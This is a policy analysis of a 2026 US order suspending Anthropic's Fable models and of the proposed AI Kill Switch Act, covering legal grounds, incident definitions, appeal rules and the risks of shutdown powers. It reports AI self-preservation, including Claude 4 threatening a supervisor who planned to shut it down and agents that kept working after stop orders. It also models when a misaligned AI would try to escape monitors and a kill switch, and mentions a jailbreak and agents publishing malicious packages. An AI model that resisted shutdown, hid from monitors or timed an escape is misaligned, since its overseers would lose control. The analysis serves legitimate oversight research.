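The department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, writing that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public regained access to Fable the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs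 on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

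The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for applying that regulation to every foreigner in the world.

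It is also doubtful that Anthropic had exported anything. Someone in Toronto who sends Fable a question gets an answer back, while the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the government might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only the company's foreign employees.
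- **Dangerous answers.** The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably includes help with a cyberattack. That would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters didn't work.
- **Any use of the model.** Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't go that far.

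Commerce could argue that a model's answers give away the model, because a rival can train its own model on enough of them (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* draws a close parallel with ordinary software that weakens this argument. The rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code.

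Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". No court has ruled on the question. Legion, a legal technology company that used Fable, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

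The department can therefore try the same argument again. An executive order of 2 June invited AI developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, and said explicitly that this was voluntary. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the department had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't take part, according to S&P Global (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration had already asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations. The government needs no legal basis to make such a request, and a company that receives one has no order to appeal.

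### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the jailbreak gave Fable the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Fortune's (2026) summary of his account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, described something much smaller. It said the technique "essentially consists of asking the model to read a specific codebase" and fix its flaws. Fable had found a few minor, already known weaknesses. The company later added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. Every model Anthropic tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same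 demonstration.

The evidence favours Anthropic's view of how serious the jailbreak was. The danger of a bypass depends on the help it unlocks, and a criminal could have got this help from a weaker model without one. That comparison comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The government has not published its own assessment. Kessler insisted that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

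The administration may have feared what the next jailbreak would make possible. Officials told Axios that Mythos posed a new level of danger and that they didn't see other companies' models as comparable threats. Anthropic accepts that nobody can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so it tries to keep them narrow or expensive. It says no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a whole class of harmful abilities. If that assurance was wrong, waiting for proof could have been harmful. But the same fear applies to any sufficiently capable model with imperfect safeguards, so it supports a general rule more than a letter to one company.

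The order also fitted the stated problem badly. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, and the order would have left that criminal free to use Fable. It would make more sense as a response to another worry that Herrera and Nolan describe, citing The Washington Post. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If foreign access to Mythos was the main concern, officials could have taken the much narrower step of removing those organisations from the list.

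### What users lost

Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most customers could switch to a weaker one. But Legion, whose software developers include Canadians working in Canada, told the court that it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. Organisations abroad that had been using Mythos to repair their own software also lost access to it, while the weaknesses they were looking for remained.

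Some effects outlasted the order. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, it could obey a similar order by cutting off foreigners but not Americans, which might make such an order politically easier to give.

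### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Six days after the order, Representative Ted Lieu and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, wrote to Lutnick asking what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Lieu's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

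The text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system or builds one into its own product, if the company also offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the thresholds could change.

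Each covered company would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down, but it would not have to delete anything. A company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the weights and its records of what the system did, which would allow an investigation and a restart.

The Secretary could give such an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

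1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a covered system down.
2. The system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights without permission.

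The thresholds vary widely. Nine deaths would not meet the second definition. The third and fourth require no harm, so an AI office assistant that hid a failed step from a monitor could count. If the first definition includes an agent that keeps working, as some did in the tests by Biyani and colleagues, a widely used model could produce many covered incidents. Companies would have to report each one within 15 days of learning of it, and officials might struggle to find the serious ones.

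Fifteen days is also long enough that a company could obey the reporting rule and still leave the Secretary unaware of an incident until it was over.

### From throttling to shutdown

The bill directs the Secretary to consider a graduated response. A company might first slow a model or limit its computing power, then disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or shut it down. Customers might move to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

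The Secretary would only have to "consider" the idea and could reject it when writing the rules. An emergency order, however, would have to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. That requirement could have made a difference in June, because the remedy that ended the dispute was one of the milder options on this list. Anthropic now blocks the type of request that Amazon used and sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Fable handles everything else.

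The bill allows graduated measures when there is evidence of "a credible risk" of a covered incident, but it allows the emergency power only after an incident has occurred. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, describes it as letting the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophe. The emergency power is narrower than that. If officials learned that a model was about to attack a power grid, they would have to find some earlier concealment or disobedience that counted as an incident before using the emergency power, though the bill's definitions are broad enough that they often could.

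### How a company could object

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. Silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. Had these rules applied to the June order, Anthropic could have asked for reconsideration until 14 June and would have had an answer by 19 June, eleven days before the government lifted the order. The models would have stayed off in the meantime, because a request for reconsideration doesn't suspend an order.

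Only the company that received the order has these rights. Legion, a customer, would have had to look for another law to sue under, even though it said the loss threatened its survival.

The bill also sets no standard of proof. The Secretary must "determine" that an incident occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement or have to hear from the company first. Judges would have to decide how closely to examine that finding, and conflicting rulings in an earlier dispute give little idea of what they would do. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company insisted on barring its models from autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A California judge found the label to be "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation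 was 'illegal and baseless'*. But a divided panel of the Washington appeals court, which would hear challenges under the bill, held that national security concerns justified excluding the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

### What if a company refused?

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million for other violations. The larger fine is heavy for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, but much lighter for a large one. Suppose a company earns $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, and half of that comes from the model it has to shut down. It would lose $50 million a day in revenue by obeying the order, but pay at most $20 million a day in fines by defying it.

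The stronger threat is a lawsuit. The Secretary could ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, and executives who ignored one could go to jail for contempt. But a lawsuit takes time, and *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut a data centre's electricity quickly. Backup power could also keep the centre running, as it did in two recent cases where data centres lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

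The bill requires an audit after a company reports that it has carried out an order, but no rehearsal beforehand, so the first full test of a switch might be a real emergency. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, fears "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only the minimum the government requires, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). Regular drills would answer part of that criticism, because a company would have to show that its switch worked. They would not address his other objection, that officials are more likely to misuse the power than to stop an attack with it.

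### Would the bill have applied in 2026?

The bill might not have applied to either the June order or the Hugging Face breach, although Lieu's office presented it as a response to both.

In June, nobody had reported deaths, major damage or a model hiding from its monitors. The fourth kind of incident is the closest fit, because it includes a system that disobeys its developer in a "high-stakes context". But a jailbroken model is doing what its user asks, not pursuing a goal of its own. The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning organised attempts to find a system's flaws, and Amazon's researchers were stress-testing Fable when they found the jailbreak. Homeland Security would therefore probably have had no power to act. Commerce could still have sent the same letter, because the bill does not change its export powers.

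The testing exclusion also makes it unclear whether the bill covers the Hugging Face case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test of the kind the bill excludes. Homeland Security could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a company could put any attack outside the government's authority by calling it a test. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test could settle the point.

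The bill may not cover a model that its maker uses only internally. Such a model might write code for its successor and start hiding changes from the company's monitors. Because this would happen outside a test, the concealment would be a covered incident if the model were covered. But a company is covered only if it makes "such technology" available to others and earns $500 million from it. If "such technology" means the particular model, an internal one is exempt. If it means any system above the $100 million threshold, a company that sells one large model is covered for all its large models. The bill elsewhere refers to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which favours the wider meaning. Under either meaning, a laboratory that built a dangerous model but sold nothing would be exempt.

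The same wording also affects whether the law covers new models. Fable 5 earned nothing in 2025 because it didn't exist, so under the narrow meaning it would have been exempt throughout 2026. Every new model would be exempt until at least the following January, during the months when people know least about it.

Open-weight models are also mostly outside the bill's scope, because a company that publishes weights without hosting the model offers no service for the bill to regulate. A large cloud company that earned enough from hosting the same model could be covered, but only for its own service.

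### Where the bill stands

On 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the bill dies and he will have to introduce it again. He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control both chambers and have elected him to their fourth-highest post in the House.

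Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three AI bills before the Senate in mid-September, none with a date for a vote. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. A separate bipartisan bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the government's standards agency write guidance on controlling AI agents but would not give anyone the power to stop them.

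President Trump may be the larger obstacle. He said in April that there should be a kill switch, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has objected to anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged "self-policing". In September the heads of the largest AI companies signed a mostly voluntary accord with him. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees opportunities for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

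### California's two attempts

California nearly required a kill switch in 2024, two years before Lieu's bill. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to cut off a customer.

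California's SB 1047 would have applied earlier in a model's development than the federal bill, because its shutdown duty began before training. The duty also didn't depend on sales, so it would have covered a large enough model even if only its maker used it. But the bill gave no official an emergency power to order a shutdown. Developers would have had to write down in advance when they would shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who broke the law.

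Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of their use, and could give the public false confidence while smaller models caused harm. The federal bill's $100 million threshold is open to the same objection, although the Secretary may consider a system's abilities when updating the threshold.

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch for advanced systems, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). He blamed the federal government's "abject failure" to oversee AI. Congress could still limit what the state does with the panel's advice. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed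 keeping state laws that offer stronger protection. Lieu accepts national rules only if states may exceed them.

### Britain and the European Union

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed adding an AI kill switch to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but the government rejected his amendment in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, the government argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop others from building or misusing them abroad.

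That is true of an attack from overseas, but a domestic power could still be useful if British officials wanted to disconnect a model from a hospital network or stop one running in a British data centre. They have little existing law to rely on. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Export Control Act 2002 could apply to AI software leaving the country but would not directly stop a British company from using it at home. In June, British users lost access to Fable because of a decision in Washington in which the British government had no formal part.

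The European Union's AI Act provides for two kinds of stop. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run essential services. Once the rules for these systems apply, the people overseeing one must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The organisation using the system therefore controls the switch, and it is more likely than a ministry to notice that something has gone wrong.

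Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model such as Fable to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $36.5 billion in revenue, 3% would be about $1.1 billion, equal to 55 days of fines at the American bill's highest rate.

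The European procedure is slower. A company normally has at least ten working days to give its views before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent. The TechRadar article, by an executive at a software company, describes EU law as a system of continuous monitoring with no "red button". That is correct for Article 55, which the piece discusses, but it leaves out the other two articles. A model withdrawn from the European market would still run everywhere else.

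### Who decides, what stops and when?

Klaassen and Frazier raised these questions about kill switches in general, and the June order clearly answered only the question of who decides. Lutnick signed the letter, and Kessler testified that other departments had not reviewed it and didn't need to. An ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments. An application to export one item could therefore get more scrutiny than an order that took a model away from hundreds of millions of people.

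Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". If an outside assessment were required, the official who wanted a shutdown could not also be the one to declare the model dangerous. Assessments take time, so an emergency rule would have to let the official act first and get the assessment afterwards.

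An order can shut off more than its author intends. Lutnick's letter restricted a group of people, but Anthropic could obey only by withdrawing two models. A rule could require officials to ask first what the company can technically do, and then choose the narrowest measure that would work. The federal bill's list of required abilities would help, because if a company can suspend one account or one pattern of use, the government has an alternative to a full shutdown.

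The hardest question is when to order a shutdown. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, point to refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers there can agree on a dangerous pressure in advance. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for a jailbreak, though Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's own account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first measure. Companies have an interest in a scale that makes their problems look small, so regulators would need to test the scores themselves.

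Even with good measurements, longer shutdowns should require more evidence. Suppose that stopping a model costs its users and its maker $100 million a day, and that officials fear an attack that would cause $10 billion in damage. A one-day shutdown is worth the cost if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing the attack. That threshold rises to 7% for a week and 18% for 18 days, the length of the June shutdown. Officials could reasonably act on thin evidence for a day or two, but they should have to produce more to continue.

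In American courts, a temporary restraining order granted without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days, though the judge can extend it for good cause. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such limit, so an order would remain in force until the Secretary or a court lifted it.

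## Can a kill switch itself do harm?

A kill switch could do more damage than it prevents if a shutdown order outlasts the evidence for it. Critics describe five other risks. Attackers could seize the switch, or its holder could use it against rivals and critics. A false alarm could halt services that people depend on. Having a switch may make everyone less careful, and the prospect of a shutdown may lead companies, or even AI systems, to hide problems.

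### A target for attackers

In July 2026, the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, an opinion piece by lawyers and technologists, argued that a required switch would "invite new risks and dangers" for essential infrastructure. Banks, power grids and water systems are beginning to use AI agents. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* warns that if the companies behind those agents must be able to force them offline, an attacker who gains control of that ability can also shut them down. The article calls this a backdoor and predicts that defenders will lose the fight over it more often than not.

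People have already hijacked emergency stops. In August 2023, saboteurs halted 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting the railway's radio stop signal, according to The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack* (2023). The signal had no encryption or authentication, so anyone with suitable radio equipment could send it. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, said the system was meant to let any train or post stop all trains within a small radius. The attack disrupted traffic for hours, though the operator said passengers were in no danger.

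A March 2026 attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, is closer to what critics of AI kill switches fear. Many companies manage their staff's laptops and phones through central software that can erase a lost device. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the attackers appeared to have used this software to send a wipe command to every connected device. They erased tens of thousands of devices without malware, according to Paganini (2026). Stryker's medical products kept working, but customers had to place orders by hand through sales representatives.

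A week after the attack, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026), which would issue shutdown orders under Lieu's bill, urged companies to secure such software. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, CISA's advice included requiring a second administrator's approval before anyone can wipe devices. Such threshold approval would stop an attacker who had stolen one administrator's password, though perhaps not one who could create a second administrator account. It would also slow the response to a real emergency. A company could therefore let one person pause a single agent but require two to stop a whole service.

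For hosted models, the best reply is that a company running a model on its own servers can already turn it off, and so can an attacker who takes over those servers, whether or not Congress passes the bill. The bill would require companies to keep this ability and obey orders to use it, but it would not let officials turn models off remotely. It would create one new risk, forged shutdown orders, which companies could guard against by checking a digital signature, a check the Polish trains lacked. The argument is stronger against switches in chips, as Nvidia says, because those would let outsiders stop computers that would otherwise run without anyone's permission.

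### A weapon against rivals and critics

A government could misuse a kill switch if it can act on thin evidence, has motives other than safety, and faces no one who can overrule it in time. The June order against Anthropic gives critics some support on all three points. The R Street Institute notes that Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration, which had told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. The institute also says the jailbreak behind the order worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not restrict.

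This doesn't prove retaliation, since officials said they considered Mythos unusually dangerous. But the government published no criteria, so outsiders had little way to tell a safety decision from a political one. R Street warns that any future administration could use the same method against a company it finds inconvenient.

The AI Kill Switch Act could also be used to target individual users. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would require a company to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the model's terms of service. The Secretary could use the emergency power to order a suspension only after a covered incident, and the suspension would have to be proportionate. But a Secretary who had declared an incident might try to suspend the accounts of a newspaper or a campaign group along with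 those of real suspects, and the bill gives users no right of appeal.

Companies could misuse their switches too. A company that supplies a model to a competitor could cut off the competitor's access and call it a safety measure.

When two think tanks proposed controls on AI chips, the Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) warned that foreign users would fear a unilateral American shutdown of their computing clusters. It added that American policymakers would be outraged if another country tried this with products used in the United States. After the June order, Mondaq described British reliance on foreign AI as a systemic risk to the economy. If such fears lead other countries to build their own models, an American switch will reach a smaller share of the world's AI.

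Court review is the usual protection against misuse, but it is slow. The June order ended before any court had ruled on it. A later ruling could have discouraged the government from issuing a similar order, but it could not have restored the access users had lost.

Lieu (2026) answers in *AI is already too powerful* that the US government can already shut models down, and that in June it had to improvise by using a trade rule. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," he writes. His bill would define the incidents that justify an order and require the Secretary to report each order to Congress.

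This is a good argument for having rules, but a weaker one for Lieu's bill, which would not rule out improvisation. The Commerce Department would keep its export powers, so an official who wanted to punish a company could use either those powers or the bill.

### Halting services that people need

A false alarm would do the most harm if an essential service depended on the model, the shutdown came without warning, and nothing else could take over. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* warns that shutting down a model could disrupt critical services that rely on it. The Indian Express points out that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected, so a failure in one place could spread to others.

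The losses reported after the June order were milder, partly because Anthropic's older models stayed online. A similar order would do more damage once hospitals or banks had given AI agents work that their staff could no longer take over at short notice.

A shutdown could also weaken defences against cyberattacks. In the Arizona Daily Star's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, says AI can find and fix the insecure code that people have left across the internet, and that a kill switch could take this help away. Shutting down a hosted model would take it away from attackers and defenders alike, but attackers running an open-weight model on their own machines would keep theirs.

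When only one agent is misbehaving, a graduated response avoids most of this harm. An executive at a software company argues in TechRadar that shutting down all of a business's AI to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent, and that the business should instead be able to revoke that agent's credentials and leave everything else running. This would not be enough if the fault were in the model itself, because every agent that used the model might share it.

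Customers would then need a backup, and switching to one can be easy. Thinh Nguyen, also a law professor at Florida, told the Arizona Daily Star that an agent's harness, the program that connects a model to its memory and tools, can replace one company's model with another's. Nguyen sees this as a reason to doubt that shutting off a model would stop a rogue agent, but it also gives a hospital that loses its usual model a way to keep working.

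But a backup may fail along with the system it is meant to replace. TechRadar notes that most businesses have limited knowledge of the models behind the software they buy, so a hospital's second supplier might use the same model that officials had just stopped.

The remaining models might also lack the capacity to serve all of the stopped model's users. Suppose one model handles 40 of every 100 requests and its rivals handle the other 60 while running at 80% of their capacity. The rivals can handle 75 requests, so if the first model is stopped, they have room for only 15 of its 40. More than 60% of the displaced requests would go unanswered unless the rivals added computing power. Officials would need to decide before an emergency which customers should get the spare capacity.

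### False confidence

A kill switch could do harm even if nobody ever used it. Managers who believe they can stop an AI system at any time may give it more access than they otherwise would, or spend less on testing it. This is dangerous if the switch is less reliable than they think.

A kill switch may well do harm. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, and Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* warns that a quiet dashboard could make the problem seem over while other services are still carrying out the agent's earlier instructions.

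TechRadar describes two failures from 2026 that it says no emergency shutdown power would have prevented. In one, Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests because a configuration error had left a supposedly isolated environment connected to the internet. In the other, in May, more than 2,000 malicious packages appeared on RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, and researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI agents. A switch could not have prevented the first upload, but using it partway through could have limited the damage. A company that had neglected isolation or monitoring because it trusted its switch would have been worse off in both cases.

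These examples show that switches have gaps. It is harder to show that having one makes people careless, and the critics offer little direct evidence of that.

Regular drills would help companies judge how far to trust their switches. California's governor has asked for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms whose effectiveness outsiders would continually verify, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. But a few successful drills prove little. A switch that fails a quarter of the time would still pass ten drills in a row about 6% of the time. At one drill every six months, as ControlAI proposed, ten drills would take five years. Companies could learn faster by testing small parts of their systems every week. No drill can fully reproduce an AI system that is trying to avoid the switch or an official who hesitates to use it.

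Lieu's bill requires no drills and gives a company 30 days to correct a technical defect before the defect counts as a violation. This grace period makes it easier for the company to admit that its switch is broken, but the switch might not work during those 30 days.

### Hiding problems to avoid a shutdown

A company that reports a flaw in its model may give officials a reason to shut the model down, so it has an incentive to report less. In June, the government acted within about a day of hearing about Amazon's jailbreak. R Street asks whether the government can now do this whenever a vulnerability comes to light, "regardless of who makes the claim". A company that feared this might let fewer outsiders test its models. It might also avoid looking for problems, because the bill's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a company "becomes aware" of an incident.

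So far the largest companies have continued to disclose incidents. In July, within weeks of getting Fable back online, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real systems during tests, and it expanded the report in September. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in the same month, although it later withheld the logs from Representative Casar. These incidents affected outsiders who might have revealed them anyway, so the disclosures are weak evidence that companies report problems nobody else could discover.

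Two of the bill's provisions are meant to encourage companies to be open. One exempts the nonpublic information they submit from public-records laws, and the other requires the Secretary to consider, when setting a fine, whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily. But confidentiality makes it harder for the public to judge whether a shutdown order was justified. A promise to use the mildest effective measure when a company reports a problem promptly might encourage companies to come forward without withholding information from the public.

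An AI system that wanted to keep running would have a similar incentive. If it expected people to shut it down once they saw what it could do, it might hide its abilities or act before they noticed. Suppose the system has a 20% chance of escaping now and would have a 60% chance if it waited a year. Without a kill switch, it does better to wait. Now suppose that monitors and a switch have an 80% chance of stopping it during that year. Waiting then gives it a 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% chance of escaping, so it does better to try now.

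In this example, the switch makes the system try to escape sooner, but it also cuts the chance of success from 60% to 20%. Overall it still helps, although less than designers would expect if they assumed the system would wait. It would make things worse if the system would otherwise never have tried to escape, or if a rushed attempt did more damage than a patient one.

Claude 4's threats against a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down fit this argument. But most models in the later tests by Biyani and colleagues almost always stopped when they received an order they could check. A model has less to gain from interfering with a switch outside its reach, such as Control Room, but if it expects a shutdown, it would still have a reason to hide from the monitors.

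### What if nobody uses the switch?

Vermeer, the RAND scientist, worries instead that companies will have kill switches and not use them, because a shutdown may anger customers and lead to legal claims. He told the Arizona Daily Star that it might never be rational for those responsible for a switch to use it if they aren't liable for the damage when they fail to.

Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $50 million, and leaving the system running has a 5% chance of causing $2 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage is $100 million, so the shutdown is worthwhile if it costs nobody else much. But if the company expects to pay only a tenth of any damage, its expected cost from continuing is $10 million, and it will leave the system running. Stopping makes financial sense for the company only if it expects to pay at least half the damage.

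Making companies liable would correct this, but the rule would also have to cover mistaken shutdowns. If the same shutdown also cost customers $100 million, the total cost would be $150 million, more than the damage it was likely to prevent. A company liable only for failing to stop would shut down anyway. CyberScoop, which opposes Lieu's bill, also wants clear liability rules, so the two sides may be able to agree on this.

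Giving the switch to the government would avoid the conflict of interest, but Vermeer thinks officials would struggle to use it well. Whoever uses the switch has to act quickly and be fairly sure that a shutdown is necessary, and he thinks a model's operator is better able to do both.

Even a company that wants to stop a system may not know whether it has the authority to. IT Brew points out that when AI comes as part of a larger software product, either the supplier or the customer's technology chief might be responsible for shutting it off, so each could wait for the other. In *The Law of Stop*, summarised by Financial Express, the legal scholar Oren Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents. About 80% had no usable stop, and in four out of five of those cases the missing element was legal, not technical. This supports Lieu's case for settling authority in advance, though contracts between suppliers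 and customers could do much of that without a new federal power.

### Is a kill switch worth the risk?

Some of these harms can be weighed against the benefits in a calculation, here with invented figures. Suppose an AI disaster costing $100 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a kill switch would prevent it half the time. On average, the switch saves 0.01 × $100 billion × 0.5 = $0.5 billion a year.

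Suppose the switch also causes one false stop every ten years, at a cost of $2 billion, and that attackers have a 1% chance each year of hijacking it and causing $20 billion in damage. These risks cost an average of 0.1 × $2 billion + 0.01 × $20 billion = $0.4 billion a year, which leaves the switch with a net benefit of only $0.1 billion a year. The table shows how the result changes when one figure is changed at a time.

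| Change | Saved per year | Cost per year | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.5 billion | $0.4 billion | +$0.1 billion |
| The switch works 30% of the time | $0.3 billion | $0.4 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| The yearly chance of disaster is 0.1% | $0.05 billion | $0.4 billion | −$0.35 billion |
| The yearly chance of disaster is 10% | $5 billion | $0.4 billion | +$4.6 billion |
| A false stop costs $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.3 billion | +$0.2 billion |
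| The yearly chance of hijacking is 0.1% | $0.5 billion | $0.22 billion | +$0.28 billion |
| The yearly chance of hijacking is 3% | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion | −$0.3 billion |

With the original figures, the switch must work 40% of the time to break even. A graduated response could improve the result by making false stops cheaper, and threshold approval could improve it by making the switch harder to hijack, even if it also made the switch slower. If a second approver cut the chance of hijacking to 0.1% but the delay reduced the switch's reliability from 50% to 40%, the net gain would still rise from $0.1 billion to $0.18 billion.

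False confidence could easily cancel the benefit. Without a switch, disasters cost an average of $1 billion a year. If people became more careless because they had a switch, and the chance of disaster rose from 1% to 1.2%, the disasters it failed to prevent would cost $0.6 billion a year. The $0.4 billion for false stops and hijacking would bring the total back to $1 billion.

The switch would be a bad investment if its owners were reluctant to use it, as Vermeer describes. If they failed to use it in half the cases where it would have worked, it would save only $0.25 billion a year. They might also cause half as many false stops, but attackers could still hijack the switch, so its cost would fall only to $0.3 billion a year. That would leave a net loss of $0.05 billion a year.

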